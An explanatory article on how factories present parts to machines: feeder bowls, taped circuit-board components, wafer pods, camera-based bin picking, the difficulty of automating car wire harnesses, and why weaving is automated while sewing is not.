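The redesign replaces the people who position plates, but somebody must still clear jams, and some shapes jam or end up wrongly oriented more often than others. Open-ended springs hook together, tapered cups stick inside one another, and thin flat parts slide over each other like roof tiles. *Design For Manufacturing/Assembly (DFM, DFA, DFMA)*, course notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, recommends closing the ends of springs and adding features that stop tapered parts from nesting. It also recommends making a part as symmetrical as possible or else exaggerating its asymmetry. Slightly asymmetrical parts are the hardest to orient. One feeder in Assembly Magazine's *Vision System Helps Vibratory Feeder Bowl Orient Parts* had to sort almost symmetrical parts by a single small notch, so its builder added a camera and an air jet that blows wrongly turned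 parts back into the bowl.

Part size also limits what a bowl can feed. Sprovieri's rule of thumb is that a bowl should be at least seven times as wide as the part's longest dimension. A 200 mm bracket would need a bowl at least 1.4 metres across, which even with perfect efficiency would deliver only seven or eight brackets a minute.

A factory can also orient parts away from the line and keep them in order until they are needed. Whitney describes a Sony system in which separate shaking machines fill trays with parts, and robots on the assembly line pick from the trays. Parts that jam do so at the shaker, and the line continues with trays already filled. The trays take up a lot of room beside the robot, which spends much of its time reaching across to them. Some manufacturers go further and make small parts in a continuous strip or attach them to one, so they never become loose.

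### Circuit boards: components on a tape

Electronics manufacturers use this idea on an enormous scale. In surface-mount assembly, components are soldered to flat metal pads on the surface of a circuit board. Most components reach the factory in a plastic or paper tape wound on a reel. Each lies in its own pocket under a thin cover, the same way round as the others. Holes along the edge of the tape fit the teeth of a sprocket, so the feeder can bring the next component to the picking point by turning the sprocket a fixed amount. The same method works equally well for a resistor and for a microchip many times the size, provided the tape is the right width.

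The line begins with a printer. It presses a thin metal stencil against the bare board and pushes solder paste, a mixture of tiny solder balls and flux, through holes in the stencil. When the stencil lifts, it leaves a small deposit of paste on each pad. Many lines then measure these deposits, because a board is much easier to wipe and reprint before it has components on it.

The placement machine holds the board between rails and uses a camera to find small copper marks near the board's corners. It compares the marks' positions with the design, then rotates and shifts all its programmed coordinates to match the board. Suppose two marks are 200 mm apart and the second appears 0.2 mm to one side of where it should be, so the board has turned by 0.2/200, or one thousandth of a radian. Without the correction, a component 150 mm from the first mark would land 0.15 mm out of place, which is most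 of the width of the smallest resistors.

A suction nozzle then lifts each component from its tape. Another camera measures how the component sits on the nozzle, and the head corrects for any offset before setting it down in the paste. Both cameras view a known object close to its expected place, so they only have to measure a small error.

This arrangement allows high speeds. ASMPT's *Best-in-class hardware* gives a rate of 96,000 components an hour, or 27 a second, for a machine that occupies 1 by 2.23 metres. Dataweek's *A new era in placement technology* (2026) reports that the company's newer SIPLACE V performs up to 30% better in real use. But makers' ratings assume favourable conditions. JHIMS's *SMT Pick and Place in 2026*, a guide from an equipment vendor, estimates that machines rated at 80,000 to 95,000 components an hour place 50,000 to 65,000 in practice. Time spent loading feeders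 and changing products reduces output further, as Manncorp's *CPH vs Actual Throughput* explains.

The nozzles sometimes fail to pick up a component. An expert in Circuitnet's *Pick Performance for SMT Placement Machines* (2013) considered 99.95% a world-class rate of successful picks, which would mean 30 failed picks an hour at 60,000 components an hour. A failed pick rarely needs a person, because the machine can discard the component and take the next one from the same tape. The humanoid robots described earlier fail more often, but placement machines also recover more easily, because they don't have to look for a dropped resistor when the next one is already in a known place.

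After placement, the board passes through a reflow oven, which melts the solder paste and lets it cool into solid joints. The molten solder spreads over the pads and the metal ends of the components. Its surface tension tends to pull a small component towards the middle of its pads, so a resistor that the machine placed slightly crooked can come out of the oven straight. This works only if the component already touches the paste on its pads, and the pull is too weak to move heavy parts. But if the solder at one end melts first, it may pull a small resistor upright, so that the other end makes no contact.

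Cameras then inspect the finished joints, and X-rays can check those hidden beneath a chip. Published defect rates are scarce. HTNXT's *Decoding SMT Turnkey Parameters* reports fewer than 30 defects per million in a test on a smartphone board, with a well-calibrated placement machine and a carefully adjusted printer. This is a supplier's figure and probably near the best case. If it counts defects per component, a rate of 30 per million would give a board with 1,000 components about a 3% chance of at least one defect. A factory making thousands of such boards a day would have to repair or discard the defective ones.

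### What people still do on the board line

Tape keeps components in order only until the reel runs out. A reel of small resistors commonly holds 5,000 or 10,000. If every reel held that many, a line placing 60,000 components an hour would use up six to twelve reels an hour. Reels of larger components hold fewer, so the real figure is often higher. Workers splice the start of each new tape to the end of the old one so that the machine can keep running. Splicing is itself a small part-presentation task, because the worker has to find the right reel, take hold of a limp end of tape and line up the sprocket holes exactly.

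The factory can postpone this work by loading duplicate reels, just as a machine tool carries duplicate drills. An eight-hour night at the same rate would take 48 to 96 full reels. JHIMS mentions machines with more than 140 feeder positions. That would be enough for a board with few different components, but every extra type takes a position that could have held a duplicate. Some feeders can thread a new tape automatically, and some factories use robots to exchange whole feeders. People still clean nozzles, repair worn feeders and find out why a machine has started rejecting good components.

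Connectors, transformers and other odd-shaped parts also tend to be placed by hand, often only partly because of their shape. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial instruments, describes a line whose placement machines handle connectors as well as tiny chips. Dataweek's *Premium flexible mounter* (2026) describes a machine with special heads for odd shapes that places up to 26,000 components an hour, to within about 0.03 mm for chips. If a connector arrives in a tape or a close-fitting tray and has a flat surface for the nozzle, the machine can place it much like any other component. A connector that arrives in a bag needs its own feeder, and if each board uses only one, placing it by hand may be cheaper.

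Through-hole components are harder because their wire legs must pass through holes in the board, and a machine can locate the body exactly without locating the tips of the legs. A leg bent by one millimetre misses its hole unless it is straightened, which a person does almost without thinking.

Position becomes uncertain again when workers put the finished board into its case. The board is in a known position, but the loose ends of its cables may be anywhere, and screws may have to go in from several sides. Factories that make very large numbers of one product automate some of this work with special fixtures. In other factories, workers often still do it by hand, even where a machine places 27 components a second on the boards.

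### Wafers that never go astray

Chip factories keep even better track of their product. The most advanced ones make chips on silicon wafers 300 mm across and carry them in a sealed plastic box called a front-opening unified pod, or FOUP, which holds up to 25 wafers in separate slots. Three V-shaped grooves on the underside of the box rest on three rounded pins at the loading port of each processing machine. Each pin touches its groove at two points, giving six contacts, one for each of the six numbers in the box's pose. The box therefore settles in almost exactly the same place every time, without a camera.

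A vehicle on a ceiling rail grips a standard flange on top of a box of wafers, carries the box across the factory and lowers it onto pins on the machine. The machine opens the box's door, and a robot slides a flat blade under one of the wafers. The wafer may have turned slightly in its slot, so the machine spins it past a sensor that finds a small notch in its edge. For the most precise steps, the machine also measures marks printed on the wafer, much as a placement machine measures the marks on a circuit board.

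The wafer makes hundreds of these trips before its chips are complete, and nobody needs to carry or orient it, though people still maintain the machines. The chips stay in position even after the factory saws the wafer apart, because a sticky film stretched across a frame holds them until a machine picks them off. Many end up in protective packages in the pockets of the tape that feeds circuit-board lines. Some small packages come loose during testing, and a bowl feeder may then put them back in order.

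Wafers are unusually well suited to automated handling in standard boxes. Every 300 mm wafer has the same outline whatever chips are on it, so one design of box, port and vehicle works for every product in the factory, whereas a bowl feeder usually handles only one type of part. Chipmakers and equipment suppliers had to agree on standards for the box before they could share its benefits, and few industries have a product uniform enough to do the same.

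### Picking from a bin with a camera

If a robot could look into a bin and reliably take out the part it needed, factories could do without most bowls, trays and tapes. Bin picking has improved a lot, but recent tests show which problems remain.

*Pickalo* (Tarsi, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that emptied bins of shiny metal parts using an inexpensive camera on its wrist. The software compared each view with a computer model of the part to estimate the part's position and orientation, and combined views from several directions to reduce mistakes. The robot made about 600 picks an hour, or ten a minute, and between 96% and 99% of its grasps succeeded. A bowl feeder can deliver over a hundred nuts a minute, but ten parts a minute is plenty for a lathe that spends two minutes on each part, which helps to explain why FANUC could use bin picking at Tsukuba. However, a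 grasp counted as successful if the robot moved the part safely to another bin, regardless of how it landed, so the parts ended up in another heap.

Assembly requires a robot to orient parts as well as pick them up. *Towards a Modular Bin-picking Framework for Handling Object Pose Uncertainties* (Hagelskjær, 2026) describes a robot that took parts from a bin and inserted them in a particular orientation. When it went straight from the bin to the insertion, 89% of attempts succeeded. The robot had often located the part correctly before reaching into the bin, but its fingers pushed neighbouring parts, which moved the one it was trying to grasp.

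Hagelskjær tried two remedies. In one, the robot put the part on an empty tray, looked at it again and picked it up from there. In the other, a camera checked the part's pose in the gripper, and the robot tried again if it didn't match the expected pose. Either remedy brought the success rate to 100%. With both remedies and a second view of the bin, the robot averaged 1.9 grasps per insertion. Each test stopped after 40 successful insertions, though. Forty successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%, so the result doesn't show that the robot could work all night without failing.

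A robot that grasps parts reliably may still fail to empty the bin. *Picking Bins Empty* (Töper, Yelvande and colleagues, 2026) tested picking systems on three car parts at Mercedes-Benz, with 50 identical parts in each bin. One system estimated a part's position and orientation, then used grasps that an engineer had marked on a model of the part. Its grasps succeeded 99.1% of the time, but it removed only 50.9% of the parts before it got stuck. The remaining parts lay against the walls or under others, where none of the marked grasps was possible. Another system chose its grasps directly from the camera image, without estimating position and orientation. It emptied every bin, but only 45.6% of its grasps succeeded, and it could not determine which way round it was holding a part.

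The researchers combined the two. The robot used the marked grasps when it could, and otherwise tried new ones and saved the ones that worked. This system emptied all 30 bins. In the 15 bins for which an engineer had marked grasps in advance, between 84% and 92% of attempts succeeded, depending on the part, and the robot recovered from 22 situations that would have stopped the simpler system. A person still had to put tangled parts back in the bin from time to time. The 30 bins held 1,500 parts, or about two and a half hours of work at the speed of Tarsi's robot.

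These figures also come from bins with only one kind of part, so someone or something had already sorted them. Mixed heaps are harder to pick from. Töper and colleagues cite success rates of 83.3% for grasping varied objects in simple scenes on a table and 67.9% for more complex piles of 15 objects. The robot must then identify each object, and to reach a particular one it may have to move several others first.

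Cameras therefore reduce the need for part presentation but do not eliminate it. They work best where the parts are already partly in order, as on a circuit board. *xperception* (2026) describes a similar case from the Automatica 2025 trade fair, where a robot picked up scattered pens and placed them in a laser printer that had to engrave a name at one exact spot. The pens were all alike and lay on a flat surface instead of in a deep bin. When parts come from a bin, the robot still has to bring each one into a known pose before assembling it, and Hagelskjær's tray is a simple presentation device for that purpose.

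The camera replaces much of the custom-built hardware. At Mercedes-Benz, an engineer took 30 to 45 minutes to mark the grasps for each new part, compared with 40 hours to build an average feeder bowl. The same robot can also switch between parts. For a factory that makes small batches, this may matter more than speed. But the pose estimates still depend on a model of the part's shape, and a model of a straight cable is of little help when the cable is coiled.

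## Rigidity: why cables and wire harnesses are hard to automate

The six numbers of a part's pose locate every point on it only if the part is rigid, meaning that it keeps its shape while a machine handles it. If a robot grips one end of a steel bracket in a known pose, its controller can calculate where the other end is, wherever the robot moves the bracket. A cable is deformable, meaning that its shape changes during handling. A robot can hold one end of a metre of cable in position to within a hundredth of a millimetre, but its controller can infer little from that about where the other end is.

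### How many numbers describe a cable

Imagine a 40 cm cable as a chain of 40 stiff pieces, each 1 cm long. The first piece needs six numbers, like any rigid part. Every other piece is attached to the one before it, so it needs only three more: two for the bend at the joint and one for the twist. A chain of $N$ pieces therefore needs

$$n = 6 + 3(N - 1)$$

numbers, or 123 for this cable. Shorter pieces follow a smooth curve more closely but need more numbers, and no finite number is exactly enough. This is why Zhu, ElMallah and colleagues (2026), in *WireCraft*, describe a cable's possible shapes as infinite-dimensional. Many of the 123 numbers also change whenever a gripper, a peg or another cable touches it.

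A robot seldom needs all of them. To plug in a connector, it needs the connector's six numbers and a rough idea of where the rest of the cable is, so that nothing snags. The last few centimetres of a wire are also much easier to control than the rest. If a wire sticks out sideways from a gripper, its tip sags under its own weight by about

$$\delta = \frac{wL^4}{8EI}$$

where $w$ is the weight per unit length, $L$ is the free length and $EI$ is the wire's resistance to bending. If the tip sags 1 mm with 5 cm sticking out, it sags 16 mm with 10 cm and only 0.06 mm with 2.5 cm. The formula leaves out any curl that the wire has kept from its reel, but it explains why wire-handling machines grip close to the end. There they can treat the wire almost as a rigid part.

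Taut cable is also easier to handle than slack cable, because its two end points nearly fix its shape. In *SymmGrid* (2026), a robot arm learned to put a rope into a bracket on a table while a small hanging weight kept the rope tight. After 18.5 minutes of training, the arm succeeded 99.2% of the time.

### Seeing, predicting and holding a slack cable

Cables are thin, often shiny, and block one another from view, so cameras that measure depth locate them poorly. Their movement is also hard to predict, because a push at one end travels along the whole cable and the result depends on stiffness and friction, which vary from cable to cable. A robot gripper controls only the section between its fingers. Aaron Hall, a Nissan engineer quoted in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Automating complex assembly processes*, calls a wire "almost uncontrollable unless you have a grasp on the entire thing".

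In simulation, researchers can study moving a cable separately from seeing it, because they can give the robot the exact position of everything. Zhu and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. With exact positions, the robot plugged in an Ethernet-style connector in 96% of attempts. When the same learning method used camera images instead, the success rate was 18%, and in almost half of all attempts the connector never came within 2 cm of the socket. For laying a wire in a straight channel, the success rate was 82% with exact positions, compared with 19% and 16% for two programs that learned from demonstrations and used images.

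Seeing the cable therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than moving it, at least in easy versions of these tasks. The socket had 3 mm of clearance, far more than a real connector allows, and nobody had calibrated the simulated wire against a physical one.

The team also tested a real robot arm, with 20 attempts at each task. After training only on demonstrations recorded with the real robot, it plugged in the connector in 15% of attempts, put a wire into a clip in 45% and laid one in a channel in 75%. The best mixtures of real and simulated training data raised these rates to 80%, 65% and 90%. Most failures in the channel task happened while the robot was picking up the wire, and it usually succeeded once it had a grip. In the clip task, it often left the wire resting on top of the opening. Even the 90% rate is uncertain, since 18 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate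 of about 70%.

Results from a working factory are much better. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, describe a two-armed robot on an electric-motor line at their employer, the Korean company Neuromeka. The robot pushes three flexible power cables into holes in each motor's circuit board, with 0.3 to 0.6 mm of clearance, and solders them. In 5 hours and 10 minutes it made 108 motors and completed 322 of 324 cable joints (99.4%) correctly. It took 159 seconds per motor, compared with 141 for an experienced worker.

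Much of the robot's reliability comes from recovering after a bad attempt. If a cable sticks, a load sensor under the motor detects the extra force, and the robot pulls back a few millimetres and tries again. Both failures happened because the software marked a cable as fully inserted before it was. A worker found them during routine inspection and repaired each in about 47 seconds.

On average, the robot made one bad joint every two and a half hours. But a person still had to load parts and remove finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes, which limited how long the robot could run unattended far more than the cables did. Someone also had to put the cables in a holder, although Kim and colleagues think an automatic feeder could do this. The robot's success shows that flexible cables can be inserted reliably when each one starts in a known place and has only a short distance to move.

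The humanoid robot at CATL that plugs in flexible connectors has a similar advantage, because the cables it handles are already made. According to Pandaily's *Embodied AI Humanoid Robots Deployed at CATL Battery Production Line at Scale*, it inserts test connectors into battery packs at the final testing stage. Building a harness from separate wires involves many more steps.

### From the reel to the finished harness

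A car harness is shaped like a tree, with a thick trunk of wires that divides into branches ending in connectors. Automation is common at the start of its production and becomes rarer as the wires come together.

| Step | Who or what usually does it | State of the wire |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting, stripping and crimping | Machines | One wire at a time, fed from a reel |
| Inserting terminals into connectors | Machines for some harnesses, people for others | Held just behind the terminal |
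| Routing | Mostly people | Long and slack between its ends |
| Taping and adding clips | Mostly people, with some robots | A bundle held on a board |
| Lifting into the car | People with lifting equipment | A packed bundle |
| Untangling, routing and plugging in | People | Loose branches in a confined space |

Crimping means squeezing a small metal terminal around the bare end of a wire. The terminal then has to lock into a hole in a plastic connector housing. Assembly Magazine describes machines that insert terminals in about 1.8 seconds per wire. If the insertion force rises unexpectedly, the terminal has probably hit the housing or something inside the hole. Once the terminal seems fully seated, the machine pulls back slightly to check that it has locked. The gripper can handle almost any wire, but the fixtures that hold the connectors usually have to change with the product.

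The next step is routing, in which workers typically lay the wires on a large board, around pegs that mark the route, and tape them into a bundle. At this stage, the slack middle of each wire matters as much as its ends. Each new wire also has to pass the ones already on the board without catching on them.

Undergraduates at the University of Tennessee worked on both insertion and routing in a project for Nissan, which deliberately did not involve its own harness experts. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions reports that within three months their robot could carry a wire from one point to another and repeatedly insert a 1.6 mm terminal into a 1.8 mm opening. If both are round, the terminal's centre must be within 0.1 mm of the hole's centre. The students also found that two pegs instead of 15 were enough for all the routes.

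Weber (2026), in *'Volunteer' Engineers Tackle Wire Harness Automation*, reports that somebody had to align the ends of the precut wires carefully in a staging area before the robot could grip them, so the robot had help with the hardest part of the job. Workers who build harnesses by hand hear a click and feel a slight bump when a terminal locks, and a robot needs some substitute for both. Hall said the system was not ready for manufacturing. One open question was whether the robot would have room to insert the last wire once the others had filled the connector.

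The prototype harness had 47 wires and seven connectors, which makes 94 insertions if both ends of each wire go into a connector. If each insertion succeeded 99.4% of the time, the rate of Neuromeka's robot, only 56% of harnesses would be free of failed insertions. Raising that to 95% would require the robot to fail no more than about once in 1,800 insertions. Cars also contain much larger harnesses than this kind.

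### A machine for ribbon cables

When wires are joined side by side in a flat ribbon, moving one terminal moves its neighbours, so all of them must enter the housing together. Choi, Seo and colleagues built what they believe is the first automatic prototype for this job, described in *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (August 2026). The ribbon has six terminals at each end. The holes are 2.5 mm apart in one housing and 2 mm apart in the other. Each of the 12 terminals can tilt, turn and twist, which gives 36 angles to control.

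The machine has no cameras and doesn't measure force during insertion. It relies on a mechanical guide with a separate channel for each terminal. The ends of the wires are stiff where the metal terminals are, so the channels can steer them almost like small rigid bars. Assembly has four steps:

1. **Cable alignment.** A rubber-coated wheel pushes the ribbon into the guide, whose channels spread the terminals to match the holes in the housing. Optical sensors stop the wheel when the terminal tips reach the right place.
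2. **Lean and slide.** The housing comes down until its edge touches the tips and brings them level. It then rotates by 90 degrees, so that the tips slide into the holes. The movement copies one that workers make by hand.
3. **Weaving.** The housing rocks up and down by 26.4 degrees each way for four seconds while the wheel pushes the cable forward. The rocking frees terminals that catch on the small ridges inside, and more than 90% of their length goes in.
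4. **Clamping.** The top of the guide drops by a millimetre and grips the ribbon, which stops it from slipping backwards as the terminals go fully in and lock.

The second step makes a large difference. When the housing moved straight towards the terminals, all six went in on three of 20 attempts. With the lean and slide, all six went in on 18 of 20.

In 80 trials of the whole process, Choi and colleagues counted 67 successes, or 83.75%. The rate hardly changed between the first 40 trials and the last 40. A cycle took 33 seconds with the motors limited to about half power. With 16.25% of cycles failing, the average time between failures is

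$$\frac{33}{0.1625} \approx 203 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 3.4 minutes. Over an eight-hour shift, this would mean roughly 140 bad harnesses. At full power the cycle takes about 15 seconds, so the same failure rate would produce a bad harness every minute and a half.

Most failures occurred before the cable reached the housing. In separate tests, alignment succeeded in 43 of 50 trials, and insertion succeeded in 49 of 50 when the alignment was good. The wheel pushes the ribbon some distance behind the terminals, and the flexible length in between can bend. The team plans to carry the cable by its stiff crimped ends instead. Even if this made alignment perfect and insertion stayed at 98%, a failure would occur about every 27 minutes at the slower speed.

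A failure doesn't have to stop the machine, since a later test could reject the bad harness. But the prototype can't detect its own failures or try again, and something else has to feed it the ribbon. Much of the hardware is 3D-printed, so a sturdier version might do better. A different cable or connector would need a new guide and new settings.

### Putting the harness into the car

Most harnesses reach the car factory tied up in bags or boxes. *Computer vision for non-rigid object assembly automation* (Wang, 2026) describes how workers usually install those for the passenger cabin. They first soften the bundle in an oven, because it arrives too stiff to handle easily. They lift it into the car, untie it and separate its branches. They then route each branch into place, push its clips into the car body and plug in its connectors.

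Wang thinks conveyors and ordinary robots could do the heating and lifting, because the harness is still packed in a single bundle at that stage. Automation becomes much harder once somebody unties it, because the branches move with every touch, parts of the car hide them from cameras, and the assembly line keeps moving. Wang found no effective automatic harness installation in production.

Laboratory systems usually handle the rigid pieces attached to the harness. *Overview of Computer Vision Techniques in Robotized Wire Harness Assembly* (Wang, Salunkhe and colleagues, 2023) describes robots that inserted harness clamps into an instrument panel. To find the clamps, researchers put marked covers on them and used ten fixed cameras, plus six on the robot arms. The covers take up space in a crowded car and have to be removed afterwards. Tenbrock, Durnagoez and colleagues (2025) instead had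 a robot use touch to search for the right position when installing connectors on a car door, and it succeeded in 76.7% of attempts.

Another option is for the robot to do only the pushing. Wang, Salunkhe and colleagues (2027), in *Vision-based human–robot collaboration for wire harness assembly in automotive manufacturing*, found that this reduced physical strain and kept the success rate high, but installation took longer and demanded more concentration than doing it by hand. This approach may be a good way to protect workers' shoulders and hands, but it doesn't reduce the number of workers.

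### Audi's Next2OEM project

The most ambitious attempt to automate the whole sequence is Next2OEM, a German research project that Audi led from 2023 to early 2026. It had ten partners and a budget of about €27 million, according to Tito's *TE Connectivity's Role in the Next2OEM Initiative*. In Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Has the wire harness finally become robot-ready?*, Audi engineer Ingo Busche says the project's demonstrator reached about 90% automation, compared with his figure of no more than about 10% today.

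The demonstrator occupied 400 square metres of Audi's Ingolstadt plant and made one harness, for the centre console of a current Audi. Komax Group, a project partner that makes wire-processing equipment, says machines prepared the wires, twisted some into pairs, welded others together and put terminals into connectors on a board with built-in testing. A robot then taped the bundle and attached its clips. Audi says the line also inserted the harness into the console and prepared it for installation in the car body.

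Much of the work went into changing the harness and its components to suit the machines. Partners gave the connectors standard shapes that a robot can grip, turn and insert reliably. Engineers also made the wire routes more predictable and kept the connectors accessible. Stefan Glaser of the connector maker TE Connectivity told Tito that a small slip in a gripper can stop the whole process, and that brackets, seals, cable ties and splices must also suit automatic handling.

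The line passed on information as well as parts. After one machine places a connector, the next can use the connector's known position instead of searching for it again. Keeping such records is a large task even for a small product. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions reports that the harness had only 85 lines in its parts list, but the digital model linking product, process and machines had 3.8 million nodes.

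The 90% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it measures. The partners don't report a failure rate or how long the line can run unattended. If a person still did a tenth of the work on every harness, the line could never run unattended for longer than it takes to make one. Some of the partners also have products to sell. Komax supplied machines for the demonstrator, and TE Connectivity hopes to sell connectors designed for robots.

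TE Connectivity's *Next2OEM* (2026) acknowledges that "numerous technical and procedural challenges remain", particularly with complex harnesses. In *Complete automation requires a revolution*, an interview on the website of the machine maker Komax Group, Busche says he considers automation "hardly possible at the moment" for harnesses made to each customer's order, such as those for a car's interior. He describes the project's results as pre-industrial and warns that harness makers would have to invest much earlier and wait longer for their money.

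The low starting point also has an economic cause. For decades, carmakers have bought harnesses from low-wage regions such as North Africa and Eastern Europe, where there was less reason to replace workers with machines. Busche says suppliers in China and Japan could already achieve similar automation step by step. The 10% figure therefore understates what machines can do, and the 90% figure comes from a small harness chosen for a demonstration.

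### Shorter harnesses through zonal wiring

Carmakers can make the harness easier to handle by changing the car's electrical layout. Traditionally, they grouped electronics by function, such as audio or air conditioning, so wires from one system could run the length of the car. In a zonal layout, each device connects to a nearby controller, whatever its function, and the controllers connect to a central computer.

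If ten devices at the back of a car each need one wire to a control unit 4 metres away, they use 40 metres of wire. With a zonal controller half a metre from each device, the ten wires total 5 metres and four shared wires to the front add 16, for a total of 21 metres. The ten short wires also form a compact harness that a robot can lift and position more easily. BMW's zonal design for its Neue Klasse cars uses 600 metres less wire than before and makes the harness about 30% lighter, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions.

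Extra controllers can cancel some of the gain because they bring many connections together in a small space, where robots have the least room to work. Ole Mende, Audi's head of wiring systems, says in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Wire harness manufacturing 2026* that the number of outside connections now determines the size of these controllers. Smaller harnesses also need to be joined to one another. For the ID. Polo, Volkswagen instead merged the interior and front-end harnesses into one, which removed six coupling points and lowered production costs. The merged harness is probably more awkward for a robot to carry, but the robot has fewer connections to make.

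### If the harness were frozen stiff

If a factory could freeze a finished harness in the shape it will have in the car and thaw it after installation, the problems of seeing, predicting and holding a slack cable would largely disappear. Six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, would describe where the whole harness is. Its branches couldn't tangle, locating one connector with a camera would give the positions of all the others, and a robot could predict where every part would go.

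A rigid harness would be harder to install in the car, though. It would be several metres across, too large to fit through a door opening, and its branches couldn't bend around the car's structure. Workers heat harnesses in an oven to make them easier to bend. The console harness in Next2OEM avoids part of this conflict because the console is a rigid carrier, so a robot can move the console and the harness inside it as one part. This works for a compact section of the car, but no single carrier could hold the wiring for the whole interior.

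Even if a wire harness were rigid, its branches would make it hard to install. A rigid harness with seven connectors would have to line up with seven sockets at once, and if one branch were a few millimetres out, moving the harness to correct it would disturb the other six. With a flexible harness, a worker can plug in one connector at a time. Some sockets would also still be behind panels or deep in corners, where a gripper has little room.

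Freezing would not reduce variety either. Tito quotes Glaser as saying suppliers build thousands of unique harnesses by hand, often in lots of one. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions reports that one existing Volkswagen connector system has more than 1,000 variants, which can combine into about 200,000 configurations. A machine would still need the right parts, fixtures and instructions for each configuration.

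Car factories offer a rough check on this thought experiment. Wang notes that the body shop, where robots weld the car's metal structure, is far more automated than final assembly. The check is rough because final assembly includes not only harnesses but also engines, windows and wheels, which are rigid.

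## Continuous and cut materials: why weaving is automatic and sewing is not

Limpness alone does not make a material hard to process automatically. Weaving, printing and coil winding all use limp materials, yet they need fewer workers than the factories that make wiring harnesses for cars. Yarn is much limper than car wiring, but a loom weaves thousands of strands into cloth at several hundred rows a minute, and one weaver commonly looks after a dozen or more looms. Printing presses pull paper along at ten metres a second, and winding machines wrap copper wire thinner than a hair into coils.

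In all three cases, the material reaches the machine as one long piece under tension. A strand pulled tight between two guides sags in the middle by about

$$s = \frac{wL^2}{8T}$$

where $w$ is its weight per unit length, $L$ is the distance between the guides and $T$ is the tension. A fine cotton yarn that weighs 0.02 grams per metre, under a pull of 0.1 newtons (the weight of ten grams), sags by only 0.25 mm over a metre. The formula for a wire sticking out of a gripper included the wire's resistance to bending, but this one doesn't. The guides and the pull determine where a taut yarn lies, so its limpness hardly matters to the loom.

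Tension makes a sheet even simpler to describe. A 30 by 40 cm shirt panel with a grid of points 1 cm apart has 31 × 41 = 1,271 points. Describing the crumpled panel takes up to 3,813 numbers, three for each point, though fewer would do because cloth hardly stretches. The same cloth pulled tight between two rollers needs about three: how far it has advanced, how far it has shifted sideways and how tight it is.

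### How rollers control a limp material

In roll-to-roll processing, a machine unwinds a long sheet from one roll, prints, coats or otherwise treats it, and winds it onto another. One way to keep the sheet tight is to run the second roller slightly faster than the first. If their surfaces move at speeds $v_1$ and $v_2$, the tension is roughly

$$T = EA\,\frac{v_2 - v_1}{v_1}$$

where $E$ is the stiffness of the material and $A$ is the area of its cross-section. For paper 1 metre wide and 0.1 mm thick, with a stiffness of 4 gigapascals, a speed difference of 0.1% gives a tension of 400 newtons. If the second roller ran 0.1% too slowly instead, a press running at ten metres a second would collect a centimetre of loose paper every second. The machine therefore measures the tension and keeps adjusting the motors. A moving sheet also tends to meet a roller at right angles, so the machine can steer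 it sideways by tilting a roller slightly.

Coil winding also uses a continuous material held under tension. Copper wire runs from a spool through a brake, which sets the tension, and then through a nozzle. The machine turns the core of the coil while the nozzle moves sideways by one wire's width per turn. Some makers of electric-car motors cut the copper into pieces first, but the pieces are thick bars, bent like hairpins, that keep their shape without tension.

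Continuous material causes problems when it runs out or breaks. A paper roll 1.2 metres across with a 15 cm core holds about 11 km of paper 0.1 mm thick, which lasts less than 19 minutes at ten metres a second. Large presses join a new roll to the old one without stopping, but a person or a vehicle still has to bring the new roll.

A yarn break gives less warning. On many looms, each lengthwise yarn holds up a small metal strip. If the yarn snaps, the strip falls and stops the loom, and a weaver finds and ties the loose ends. If a loom inserts 600 crosswise yarns a minute and stops twice for every 100,000, it runs for an average of 83 minutes between stops. A weaver with 20 such looms would therefore have a stop to fix about every four minutes. Weaving needs very little labour per metre of cloth, but a hall full of looms could not run overnight unattended. Mills reduce breaks by coating the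 yarn, often with a polymer called PVA, which Hackaday (2016) describes as common practice.

### Where a shirt begins to need hands

Sewbo, an American company that develops automated sewing, describes how the bottleneck in making clothes has moved. Machines took over textile production in the 18th century. The sewing machine then moved the bottleneck to the cutting room. Computer-controlled cutters removed that bottleneck in the 20th century, which left assembling the pieces as the remaining one.

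People become necessary once the cloth is cut. Until then, it is on a roll or spread in layers on a table, and its position is known. A computer-guided knife cuts through all the layers at once and leaves stacks of loose pieces. Somebody then has to lift a single piece, or ply, from each stack. A suction gripper may lift the ply underneath as well, because air passes through porous cloth, and loose fibres at the cut edges can hold neighbouring plies together. Inventors have tried pins, brushes and rollers, but each suits only some fabrics and shapes.

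The next job is to lay one piece on another and match their sewing lines, which run a short distance inside the edges. This takes about 75% of sewing time, according to *Robotic Fabric Alignment System for Sewing Using Global Local Weighted ICP* (Dong, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026). The edges are an unreliable guide because cloth shrinks and frays, and a blunt knife or a shifted layer makes the cut inaccurate.

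On a curved seam, the edges should not match. Suppose the seam between a sleeve and an armhole has a radius of 120 mm, and both pieces extend 10 mm beyond the stitches. The sleeve's edge curves outwards, so its radius is 130 mm, while the armhole's edge curves inwards, so its radius is 110 mm. The sewing lines are equally long, but the sleeve's edge is 18% longer than the armhole's. Because the pieces curve in opposite directions, they can't lie flat with their sewing lines aligned, so a worker lines up a few centimetres at a time and lets the rest of the cloth bunch up out of the way.

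A sewing machine controls only the small area of cloth around the needle, where a toothed strip underneath pushes the cloth forward and a metal foot presses down on it. The worker controls the rest of the cloth by hand.

### Making the cloth stiff for a while

Sewbo temporarily stiffens cloth, much as freezing stiffens the wire harness in the thought experiment. It uses a substance that washes out in water, and in 2016 it made a T-shirt this way with a robot arm and a sewing machine.

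Engineers from Siemens, Sewbo and Levi's developed the idea further, and *Robotic Automation in Apparel Manufacturing* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) describes their robot. It uses a camera to find each stiffened piece on the table, comparing the piece's outline with the digital drawing that guided the cutter. Three numbers are enough to describe where the piece lies, two for position and one for angle, as for a metal plate. A suction gripper carries the pieces to an ultrasonic welder, which joins them at a few spots so that they can't slip apart. The robot then moves the joined pieces under the needle, using a second camera to follow the edge and correct the path.

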